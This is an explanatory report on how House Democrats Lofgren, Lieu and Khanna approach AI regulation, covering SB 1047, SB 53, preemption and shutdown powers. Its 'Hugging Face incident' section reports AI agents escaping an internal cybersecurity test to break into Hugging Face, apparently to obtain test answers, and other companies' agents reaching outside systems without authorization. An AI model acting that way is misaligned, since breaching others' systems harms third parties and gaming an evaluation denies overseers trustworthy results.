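# Zoe Lofgren, Ted Lieu and Ro Khanna on AI: how House Democrats from technology districts have positioned themselves

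## The members, their districts and the Democratic dispute over AI

Zoe Lofgren, Ted Lieu and Ro Khanna are California Democrats in the United States House of Representatives. Lofgren and Khanna represent parts of Silicon Valley, and Lieu represents a stretch of the Los Angeles County coast. All three have helped shape how their party talks about artificial intelligence (AI), though they approach it differently. Lofgren opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Lieu co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI. Khanna argues for what he calls "progressive capitalism", a market economy in which government taxes, invests and sets rules so that most people share in technology's gains.

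Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats, their best result in decades, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Three House races were still undecided when the report appeared on November 24. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, with Hakeem Jeffries of New York in line to become speaker.

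Democrats have a large majority, but they cannot make law alone. President Donald Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. A Democratic AI bill will therefore need Republican votes, Trump's signature or both.

### The three members and their posts

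Lofgren represents the 18th district, which includes much of San Jose. She is the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and also sits on a Judiciary subcommittee that covers AI, according to Votewiser's *Zoe Lofgren CA Democratic Representative*. The morning after the election, she said she would seek the Science chair. Her statement, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026), is mostly about the damage she believes Trump has done to federal research. In its only sentence on AI policy, she calls for "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

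A few days later, FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) described Lofgren as the committee's expected leader and noted that the committee oversees nearly all federal research. The chair therefore has strong influence over AI research and technical standards, but less over rules for AI companies. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that when Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, discussed AI legislation in June 2026, he looked to a different committee, Energy and Commerce.

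Khanna represents the 17th district, which includes Santa Clara and Cupertino. He is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His post in January is the least certain of the three members' because the select committee is temporary and the new majority has to decide whether to renew it. Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026) that Democrats should keep it, though they grant that it has no formal jurisdiction and overlaps with standing committees. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, also argued for renewal in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). Gregory Meeks, who expects to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, is trying to bring the China panel under that committee instead, according to Newtalk's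 *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026).

Khanna's influence has never rested mainly on that post. He speaks to a national audience, and observers regard him as a possible presidential candidate in 2028. AI is only one of his causes. The day after the midterms, he posted a list of four things Democrats needed to deliver, reproduced in Votewiser's *Ro Khanna CA Democratic Representative*, that did not include AI. He called for no new money for the war in Iran, a $25 minimum wage, Medicare for All, and an end to aid and military sales to Israel.

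Lieu's 36th district includes the University of California, Los Angeles, and its surroundings, according to Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026). The district is more than 300 miles from Silicon Valley, and his standing on AI comes instead from his computer science degree from Stanford and his role as a co-chair of the House Democrats' own commission on AI, to which Jeffries appointed him. His official biography, *Meet Ted* (2012), which his office updated in August 2026, also lists seats on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees. In January he becomes chair of the House Democratic Caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber, and will be the only one of the three in the party's top leadership. He won the post unopposed, according to Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026).

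### What a technology district means for its member

In *Talking With Ro Khanna*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) asked Khanna what it was like to be a progressive Democrat representing Silicon Valley. "It's hard," Khanna answered. He put the market value of companies in and around his district at about $18 trillion, almost a third of the stock market. Five were worth more than $1 trillion each: Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Tesla.

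Apple and Nvidia have their headquarters in Khanna's district, but Google and Broadcom are next door in Mountain View and Palo Alto, in the district where Sam Liccardo succeeded Anna Eshoo in 2025. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, though it still builds cars in Fremont. Shareholders all over the world own these companies, so their market value is a poor guide to what the people living near them earn. It does show how much of the American economy is headquartered within a short drive of Khanna's constituents, and why executives there expect their representative to take their calls.

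Those constituents are a mixed group. Khanna described people in East San Jose who struggle with rent, childcare and health care, and said that they and the middle class far outnumber the technology billionaires. In 2014, he ran for Congress with endorsements from many technology leaders and lost to Mike Honda. Honda told him afterwards that there were many more leaders of parent-teacher associations than technology leaders, and that the parents supported Honda. Khanna also told Krugman that many engineers at technology companies are uneasy about inequality, addictive social media and the jobs that AI may eliminate, even if they stay for the work and the salary.

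The technology industry and the voters of a technology district can want different things, and a member who represents such a district has to choose between them more often than other members do. Khanna's support for higher taxes on billionaires "hasn't gone over well" with the industry, but nothing in his account suggests that it has lost him support among his district's voters.

Campaign money is the other usual explanation for how such members behave, but the figures are easy to misread. Federal law bars companies from giving their own funds to House candidates. Their employees may give up to $3,500 per candidate per election in the 2025–26 cycle, and a company's political action committee, which collects voluntary gifts from staff, may generally give up to $5,000. Candidates report these gifts to the Federal Election Commission, along with the employers of their larger donors. A sum described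 in the news as coming "from Google" normally combines gifts from people who work there with any from the company's committee. In a district full of engineers, that total will be high for almost any incumbent. Readers cannot tell from the total why the donors gave or whether the gifts changed a vote.

Outside groups known as super PACs, by contrast, may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a progressive House Democrat from Texas, wrote that AI companies were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into elections, probably referring to this kind of spending. He cited no filings for the figure, which he used to argue that Congress should act before the companies grew richer. If he is right about the scale, the money matters to every Democrat in a competitive seat, including those with no technology company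 in the district.

### The two wings

Democrats' disagreement about AI follows a division in the party that predates the technology. Some want to confront the largest companies. Others worry more that government has made it too hard to build things, and want to put growth first and keep rules light. These positions are the ends of a range, and few members of Congress fit either one perfectly.

The first wing has produced the more concrete proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. On November 17, 2026, two sitting House Democrats, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine, and two newly elected ones, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence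 of Michigan, urged Congress to adopt a moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Pingree objected to electricity prices, strain on the grid and pollution, so the bill's supporters include people concerned mainly about the cost of AI's electricity as well as those who fear AI itself.

Support for the moratorium is less clear. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo 2026) reported in July that a House committee was preparing to vote on data center energy legislation with no moratorium on the table. The four supporters at a November press conference are far from a majority, but the moratorium has gained more influential backers. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most bills reach the House floor, and Pingree is in line to chair a spending subcommittee.

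Sanders has also proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in major AI firms and hold it in a public fund. He argues that the companies built their models from the public's writing, art and online posts, so the public should own part of the result. The fund could pay dividends to citizens, roughly as Alaska does with its oil revenue. It would also hold voting shares and half the seats on each board, which the government could use to block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders suggested that the president could nominate people for those seats and the Senate could approve them. That would give the president considerable power over AI companies, which progressives might dislike under a president they oppose. Trump told reporters in June that he would discuss federal stakes with the companies.

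Casar proposes taxing AI providers on the tokens they process and on the computing power behind them. Tokens are small units of text that AI companies already count to bill large customers. Including computing power would prevent a company from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The rate would be higher for use by large corporations than for use by individuals. The money would pay for a public jobs program modeled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, and the government would adjust the rate so that the program created jobs as fast as AI eliminated them. Casar accepts that the tax would slow the adoption of AI and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", since a delay would give workers time to adapt.

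The second wing takes its vocabulary from *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They argue that Democratic governments have piled up so many procedures and requirements that they can no longer deliver enough housing, clean energy or infrastructure, and that liberals should judge policy by what gets built. The book doesn't set out a program for AI, but its outlook, applied to AI, favors building data centers and the power plants to supply them, and caution about rules whose costs are not yet known. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) describes the resulting bind for Democrats, who have promised relief on electricity prices and have to deliver it without stalling the AI investment that is helping to drive the economy.

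Lori Trahan of Massachusetts came closest to this position in the House in 2026, although she would probably call it balance. In June she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft AI law that she said would meet the technology's threats "without smothering American innovation". The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, opposed the suspension, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works on AI safety.

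The sharpest criticism came from the Democrats' AI commission, which Lieu leads with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. The commission announced on the day of the draft's release that it could not support it. Gottheimer is one of the party's best-known centrists, and much of the party's center sided with the unions and civil liberties groups on the power of states to regulate AI.

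Khanna is just as hard to place. He appeared at Stanford with Sanders and shared his alarm about the power of technology billionaires, but he does not want a moratorium, Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’*. He would let data centers grow if they met conditions on renewable energy and water use. He told Krugman he was neither an accelerationist nor a doomer but "an AI democrat".

The bills Democrats are likely to try first fall between the positions of the party's wings. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), summarizing a Reuters report, listed independent testing of advanced systems, stronger consumer protection, clearer rules on when a company is liable for harm, and measures on data centers. All of these raise the question of what happens to state law once Congress acts, the same question that sank Trahan's draft.

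### Floors, ceilings and frontier models

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a federal floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which is a national standard that they may not exceed.

Suppose a state requires AI developers to hire outside auditors to check their safety practices, and Congress then passes a law that requires developers only to disclose those practices. If the federal law is a floor, a developer in that state must both disclose its practices and submit to an audit. If it is a ceiling, the state can no longer enforce its audit requirement, and the developer only has to disclose.

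The choice matters only when a state wants to go further than Congress. If the federal law required audits and the state asked only for disclosure, developers would face audits with or without a ceiling. A politician can therefore support both strict federal rules and a ceiling without contradiction, and for the same reason critics of a ceiling look first at how strict the federal rules are. Congress could also block state laws without passing a standard, and developers would then face neither requirement.

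In July 2025 California State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to require public disclosures from the largest AI companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. A federal floor would leave SB 53 in force, but a federal ceiling on the same subject would stop California from enforcing any part of it that required more than the federal law.

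SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable and most expensive AI models of their time. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, the law covers models whose developers used more than 10^26 computing operations to train them. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A computing threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but it measures the computing used to train a model, not the harm the model could do.

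## Lofgren's case against SB 1047: proven harms first, and federal rules

Lofgren seldom comments on bills in the California Legislature, but on August 7, 2024, she wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047. She wanted lawmakers to address harms already observed, such as discrimination and deepfakes, before hypothetical ones. In a letter with Representative Anna Eshoo twelve days later, she added that Congress should set the rules for the most powerful models.

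### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, publish a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

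From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and they would have had to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours. These terms come from the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Lofgren was writing about an earlier version that was stricter in several respects.

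### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Lofgren began with the science, writing in the letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted online that AI safety research was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standardized tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. Yet the bill, as she read it, required them to follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not exist, and based their liability on that guidance.

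Wiener (2024) replied on August 11, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models. He added that the largest developers had promised the White House, and later an international meeting in Seoul, to test for these dangers, and that his bill would hold them to those promises. He wrote that lawmakers would never pass anything if they waited for the standards to become completely clear.

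The final text supports Wiener on the narrow point, because it required developers only to "consider" NIST's guidance. Lofgren's broader concern still applies, because the bill's central duty was to take "reasonable care", and a court would have had to decide what that meant in a field with few agreed practices. Courts have done this for other new technologies, but companies can spend years not knowing what the law requires of them.

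Lofgren also thought the bill aimed at the wrong dangers. She contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had contributed to mass casualties or weapons. Wiener replied that the bill dealt with new pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks, not human extinction. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons as a possible threat from their own models. On present harms, he said California legislators usually take up one problem per bill, and he listed nine other AI bills then before them, including measures on deepfakes and automated discrimination.

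The list mostly answers the charge of neglect, although none of the nine bills dealt with the environment or jobs. It doesn't settle how much evidence a legislature needs before acting on a harm that hasn't happened. Lofgren wanted evidence of harm, while Wiener offered signs that models were becoming able to cause it. Evidence of harm comes too late to prevent a rare catastrophe, so a legislature trying to prevent one has to rely on signs of capability, which come from the kind of testing that Lofgren considered immature.

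Lofgren also objected to the effect she expected the bill to have on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (the 2024 letters call them "open-source"). She wrote that developers would stop releasing such models if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. She cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open-weight models for now and recommended monitoring them instead.

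Wiener had the stronger argument on the kill switch. The shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, so it did not cover copies that others had downloaded. A startup that pays to use a model on the developer's servers depends on the developer to keep it running, with or without a law. Shutdown powers have since come up again in Congress, in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act.

Lofgren's concern about liability was stronger, and Wiener's reply did not really address it. Under the AGORA text, a developer had to take reasonable care that copies of its model, including unmodified copies it no longer controlled, did not cause critical harm. Responsibility passed to another company only if that company spent more than $10 million retraining the model. The bill did not require developers to guarantee that no harm would occur, and it excluded harms that relied on information people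 could easily find elsewhere. But users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a cautious legal department might well have advised against releasing one.

Finally, Lofgren warned that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe. Wiener answered that the same prediction about the state's privacy law had proved wrong. He added that the bill's duties applied to companies because they did business in California, wherever they had their headquarters or trained their models. If he read the bill correctly, a company would have gained nothing by moving to Texas, and little by withholding one model while it sold others to Californians. SB 53 has not tested Lofgren's prediction, since it requires much less of developers.

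### The August amendments and the letter from eight members

Lofgren opposed the bill but supported two of its provisions, CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies.

On August 15, an Assembly committee approved the bill with amendments, several of which the AI company Anthropic had suggested. The amendments dropped a proposed new state agency, moved oversight into an existing one, and removed the threat of perjury charges over safety certifications. The attorney general could still sue, but mainly after a harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprint of a *San Francisco Chronicle* story.

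The same day, eight California Democrats in the House asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They were Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Lieu did not sign. The eight wrote that the bill created needless risks for California's economy "with very little public safety benefit".

In his own statement, Khanna had agreed that AI needed legislation and named misinformation, deepfakes and growing inequality of wealth among the risks. But he feared the bill would be "ineffective, punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", as SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024) quoted him. Few small businesses spend $100 million training a model, so his objection makes more sense as a concern for companies that build on larger companies' open-weight models.

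Former speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Some observers suspected an electoral motive, since Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's San Francisco seat. Pelosi denied that motive in a radio interview, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

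### Whether AI safety is a federal matter

On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California Assembly. They praised the amendments, especially a new requirement for public reporting, but still opposed the bill. Part of their case resembled the arguments of Democrats who want to confront large technology companies. They warned that the bill would entrench the biggest AI developers by weakening the open-weight models that small companies rely on, and that a law covering only a few firms would give those firms influence over their regulators. Yet Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed the bill.

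Their new argument was that California should leave AI regulation to Congress. They acknowledged that they had often sided with the state against preemption, citing its privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act. But they thought the federal interest in AI was strong enough that the state should defer, because the United States was competing with China and only the federal government could negotiate AI rules with other countries.

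The Clean Air Act is easy to distinguish because Congress wrote California's special status into that law, letting the state seek permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones. Privacy is much closer to AI. Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, so California passed its own, and it binds companies that sell the same services in every state. If an industry's national reach were reason enough for California to hold back from regulating it, the state should have held back on privacy too.

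Lofgren and Eshoo had a better argument, which was that a state can achieve only so much. California can protect its residents' data even if no other state does the same. It can do much less about a dangerous open-weight model, because Californians could download one that a developer in another state released online. To prevent AI-assisted weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools that a weapon maker needs. The difference from privacy is real, but it applies mainly to open-weight models. Companies that keep their most capable models on their own servers want to do business in California, so a state law can reach them.

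Deferring to Congress also makes more sense when Congress is acting, and no federal law covered the safety of frontier models in 2024. SB 1047 would have given way to any federal law that preempted it, so California could have acted first without limiting what Congress did later. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told the eight members that if they thought state action was inappropriate, they should write a federal law to override it.

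### The veto

The amended bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, according to two releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Lofgren had not stressed this point. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He was closer to Lofgren on evidence, and his message contains a phrase from her letter, "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". His staff may have read the letter, but the shared phrase does not show that her opposition decided the matter, since many companies and investors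 were asking for the same veto.

Newsom disagreed with her about the role of the states. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, saying that Congress and the Biden administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law in the next two years. In California, Newsom appointed a group of experts to study frontier models, with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, among its leaders. Wiener then wrote SB 53, a narrower bill that the state passed into law. It made safety practices that leading developers had adopted voluntarily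 into legal duties, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that act on their own toward a goal, had escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that revisited the dispute over SB 1047 before the November election, reported that about 700 agents took part, apparently to get the answers to the test. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

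At a state hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it covers a short list of incidents that happen outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behavior by a model. The OpenAI incident began in an evaluation. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit.

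The incident weakens Lofgren's division between hypothetical and demonstrable risks. In 2024, an AI system breaking into an outside company without being told to would have counted as hypothetical. By 2026 this had happened at more than one company, so it is demonstrable by her own definition. Her narrower statement about mass casualties still holds, since nothing disclosed about these incidents is close in scale to the catastrophes SB 1047 described. But Wiener needed about a year to take the bill from a public outline to the governor's desk, so a legislature that starts work only when a risk becomes demonstrable will be at least that late.

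Wiener told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047." He has a good case on reporting. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not exempt evaluations from its reporting duty. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that a break-in for test answers did not increase that risk, and no court will decide the question.

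Nobody can show that the bill would have prevented the break-in. Its duty to test a model and add safeguards before use did not apply to models a developer was still evaluating. The duties that began before training, such as cybersecurity and a written safety plan, would have applied and might have made OpenAI more careful. A shutdown capability would have mattered only if someone had decided to use it, and OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. The yearly audits would have been in their first year, and the state's binding audit rules were not due until January 2027.

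The audits might have made more difference afterward. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had the right to see unredacted records and would have had to assess the company's internal controls. Even if that had prevented nothing, it would have told the public more about what went wrong.

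Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, but the site quoted only Khanna's reasons. He said that federal regulation would be better and called for an AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success. He blamed this method for the incident. Khanna has since put some of his concerns into a 2026 bill on self-improving AI.

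### Lofgren on state and federal law since the veto

Lofgren has become more protective of state AI laws since the Trump administration began attacking them. On December 11, 2025, the White House issued an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money over their AI laws. Lofgren called the order unlawful in a statement from her office, *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025). She said that if Trump objected to contradictory state laws, he could work with Congress on a federal standard.

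A month later she told a House hearing that some of California's AI laws were appropriate, and that Newsom had vetoed others "with the support of the delegation". That overstates the delegation's support, since only Pelosi and the eight signers, out of 52 members, had publicly opposed SB 1047. She then said that without a federal framework "we should be encouraging states to experiment", and that Congress should not preempt them, according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026).

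There was no federal framework in August 2024 either, when she told California to defer to Congress. She can fairly say that opposing one state bill is different from banning all of them, and that she thought SB 1047 was a bad experiment. Her scientific objections are consistent with both positions. But her claim that the subject belonged to Congress is hard to reconcile with what she said in 2026. In practice, she has moved toward Newsom's view that states may act while Congress does not.

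Lofgren still puts observed harms first. She began her January 14 opening statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Lofgren, 2026), with the thousands of nonconsensual sexual images that the chatbot Grok generated for users of the social network X.

Her federal work has gone mostly into the science that she found lacking in 2024. On June 25, 2026, the Science Committee approved ten AI bills, which she praised in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026). The CREATE AI Act, which the committee approved 29–0, would give researchers more access to computing power and data. Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, concerns CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. Members added a requirement that the center assess AI systems that do AI research on their own. Lofgren offered an amendment to authorize funding and then withdrew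 it, according to House Science Committee Republicans. These bills would improve the evidence available to regulators, but they don't replace the safety duties in SB 1047, and a committee vote does not make them law.

Other members have drafted federal safety duties, but with limits on state law. The Trahan–Obernolte draft would have required the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have suspended state laws, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, helped release the draft. Lofgren was not among the six members behind it.

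In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The first two provisions resemble the core of SB 1047. If such a bill reaches the House, Lofgren will have to say whether she objected to such rules themselves or only to California imposing them.

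Wiener will be in the House for the debate. He won Pelosi's seat in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded the day after the election (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026). Wiener takes office in January, when Lofgren expects to become chair of the Science Committee.

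## Lieu's approach: from the bipartisan Task Force to shutdown powers

Ted Lieu did not join the House members who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. At the time, he and a Republican colleague were leading a task force looking for AI policies both parties could accept. He has generally tried to regulate AI in steps and with Republican partners. In 2026 he went much further, demanding that the federal government have the power to order the most powerful AI systems shut down.

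Lieu initially called for a dedicated federal agency to oversee AI, writing in a January 2023 *New York Times* essay that unregulated AI freaked him out. Congress never created one. In July 2026, he told a conference that he was "still freaked out" and that AI had advanced faster than he had thought possible, according to *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

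### The Task Force and its report

Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries set up the Task Force in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. Jay Obernolte was the chair and Lieu the co-chair. The Democrats included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who later proposed the data center moratorium with Sanders, and Anna Eshoo and Ami Bera, who signed the letter against SB 1047. Lofgren and Khanna were not members. Johnson and Jeffries asked the group to consider how America could keep its lead in AI and "guardrails that may be appropriate", according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries.

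The Task Force released its report on December 17, 2024. The report is 273 pages long (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*) and has 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (quoted from the report in Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*).

Most of the report's guiding principles are broad aims, such as promoting innovation and keeping people at the center of AI policy. Those with practical consequences concern how Congress should regulate. Under these principles, lawmakers should first ask whether AI has created a new problem or whether existing law already covers it. Where new rules are needed, they should prefer sectoral regulation, in which the agencies already in charge of each field write its AI rules. They should also work incrementally, because the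 technology changes too fast for one law to settle the matter.

Sectoral regulation has a clear advantage in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical devices, so it knows more about the risks of software that reads scans than a new AI agency would. The approach works less well for frontier models, which do not belong to any one field. A model that drafts letters for a hospital may also be able to find security flaws in a bank's software, and no agency is clearly in charge of the model itself.

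The Task Force's members recommended that federal agencies tell people when AI plays a role in government decisions. They also wanted the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure to bear most of its cost, an early response to complaints about data centers and electricity prices. On preemption, they explained that Congress could set floors, ceilings or a mixture, but they did not choose among these options. They recommended a study of existing federal and state rules.

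None of the 15 chapters is devoted to catastrophic risk, which comes up mainly in the chapter on open and closed models. In that chapter, the members found little evidence for restricting open-weight models. They advised Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats, to assess whether AI makes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to build, and to keep monitoring open models. Lofgren had made a similar argument four months earlier.

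### Criticism of the report, and what became law

Business groups liked the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) noted that the findings "closely align" with its call for sector-specific regulation based on risk. The recommendations would have placed few new duties on AI developers, though the Chamber's approval doesn't prove they were weak. Many asked Congress to study, monitor or support something. A member could endorse nearly all of them without deciding what OpenAI or Google should have to do before releasing a model.

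Lieu defended the report as a consensus document. In the release from Jeffries's office, he said that finding agreement across parties "is not easy" on a subject as complex as AI, and he called the report "only the first step". That defense has some force, since a group that included both Ocasio-Cortez and conservative Republicans was unlikely to agree on strict rules for developers. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) also described the report as "consensus-driven". But the report's value as a first step depends on what Congress did next, and Congress has done little.

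The Task Force's recommendations overlap most clearly with later law on deepfakes. The Task Force urged Congress to counter them, and in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. Senators had introduced the bill before the Task Force reported, so the report deserves little credit for it.

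In July 2026, Lieu said he could not name "a single law" with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term. The Take It Down Act is a fair counterexample, though it puts no duties on the companies that develop frontier models. His complaint was accurate about laws governing those companies. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

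### The Democratic commission and the Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jeffries later gave Lieu a second group to lead, the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, made up only of Democrats. It was to meet through 2026 and develop policy with people from outside Congress, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Ted Lieu Co-Chairs New House Democratic Commission on AI*. Roll Call reported that the commission was also preparing policies for Democrats to take up if they won the House.

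The commission is best known so far for rejecting Obernolte and Trahan's draft law, informally called the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws for three years. On June 4, 2026, the day the draft came out, Lieu and his co-chairs wrote in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

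Lieu gave more specific reasons at a press conference the following week, according to Legis1. He said the draft did not cover "a lot of issues" and faulted its sponsors for not building a consensus before they released it.

The first reason is a little surprising, because the Task Force had advised Congress to legislate in steps, and any step leaves issues out. It makes more sense as an objection to preemption. States can fill the gaps in an incomplete federal law, but if the law also stops them from acting, the gaps remain until Congress returns to the subject. The second reason fits Lieu's record better, since he had spent most of 2024 looking for agreement with Obernolte. In 2026 Obernolte had a Democratic partner but lacked the support of the Democrats' AI commission.

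### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu introduced his own bill seven weeks later with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, version on Lieu's website), would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The department would act through its cybersecurity agency, so the bill follows the Task Force's preference for existing agencies over a new AI regulator.

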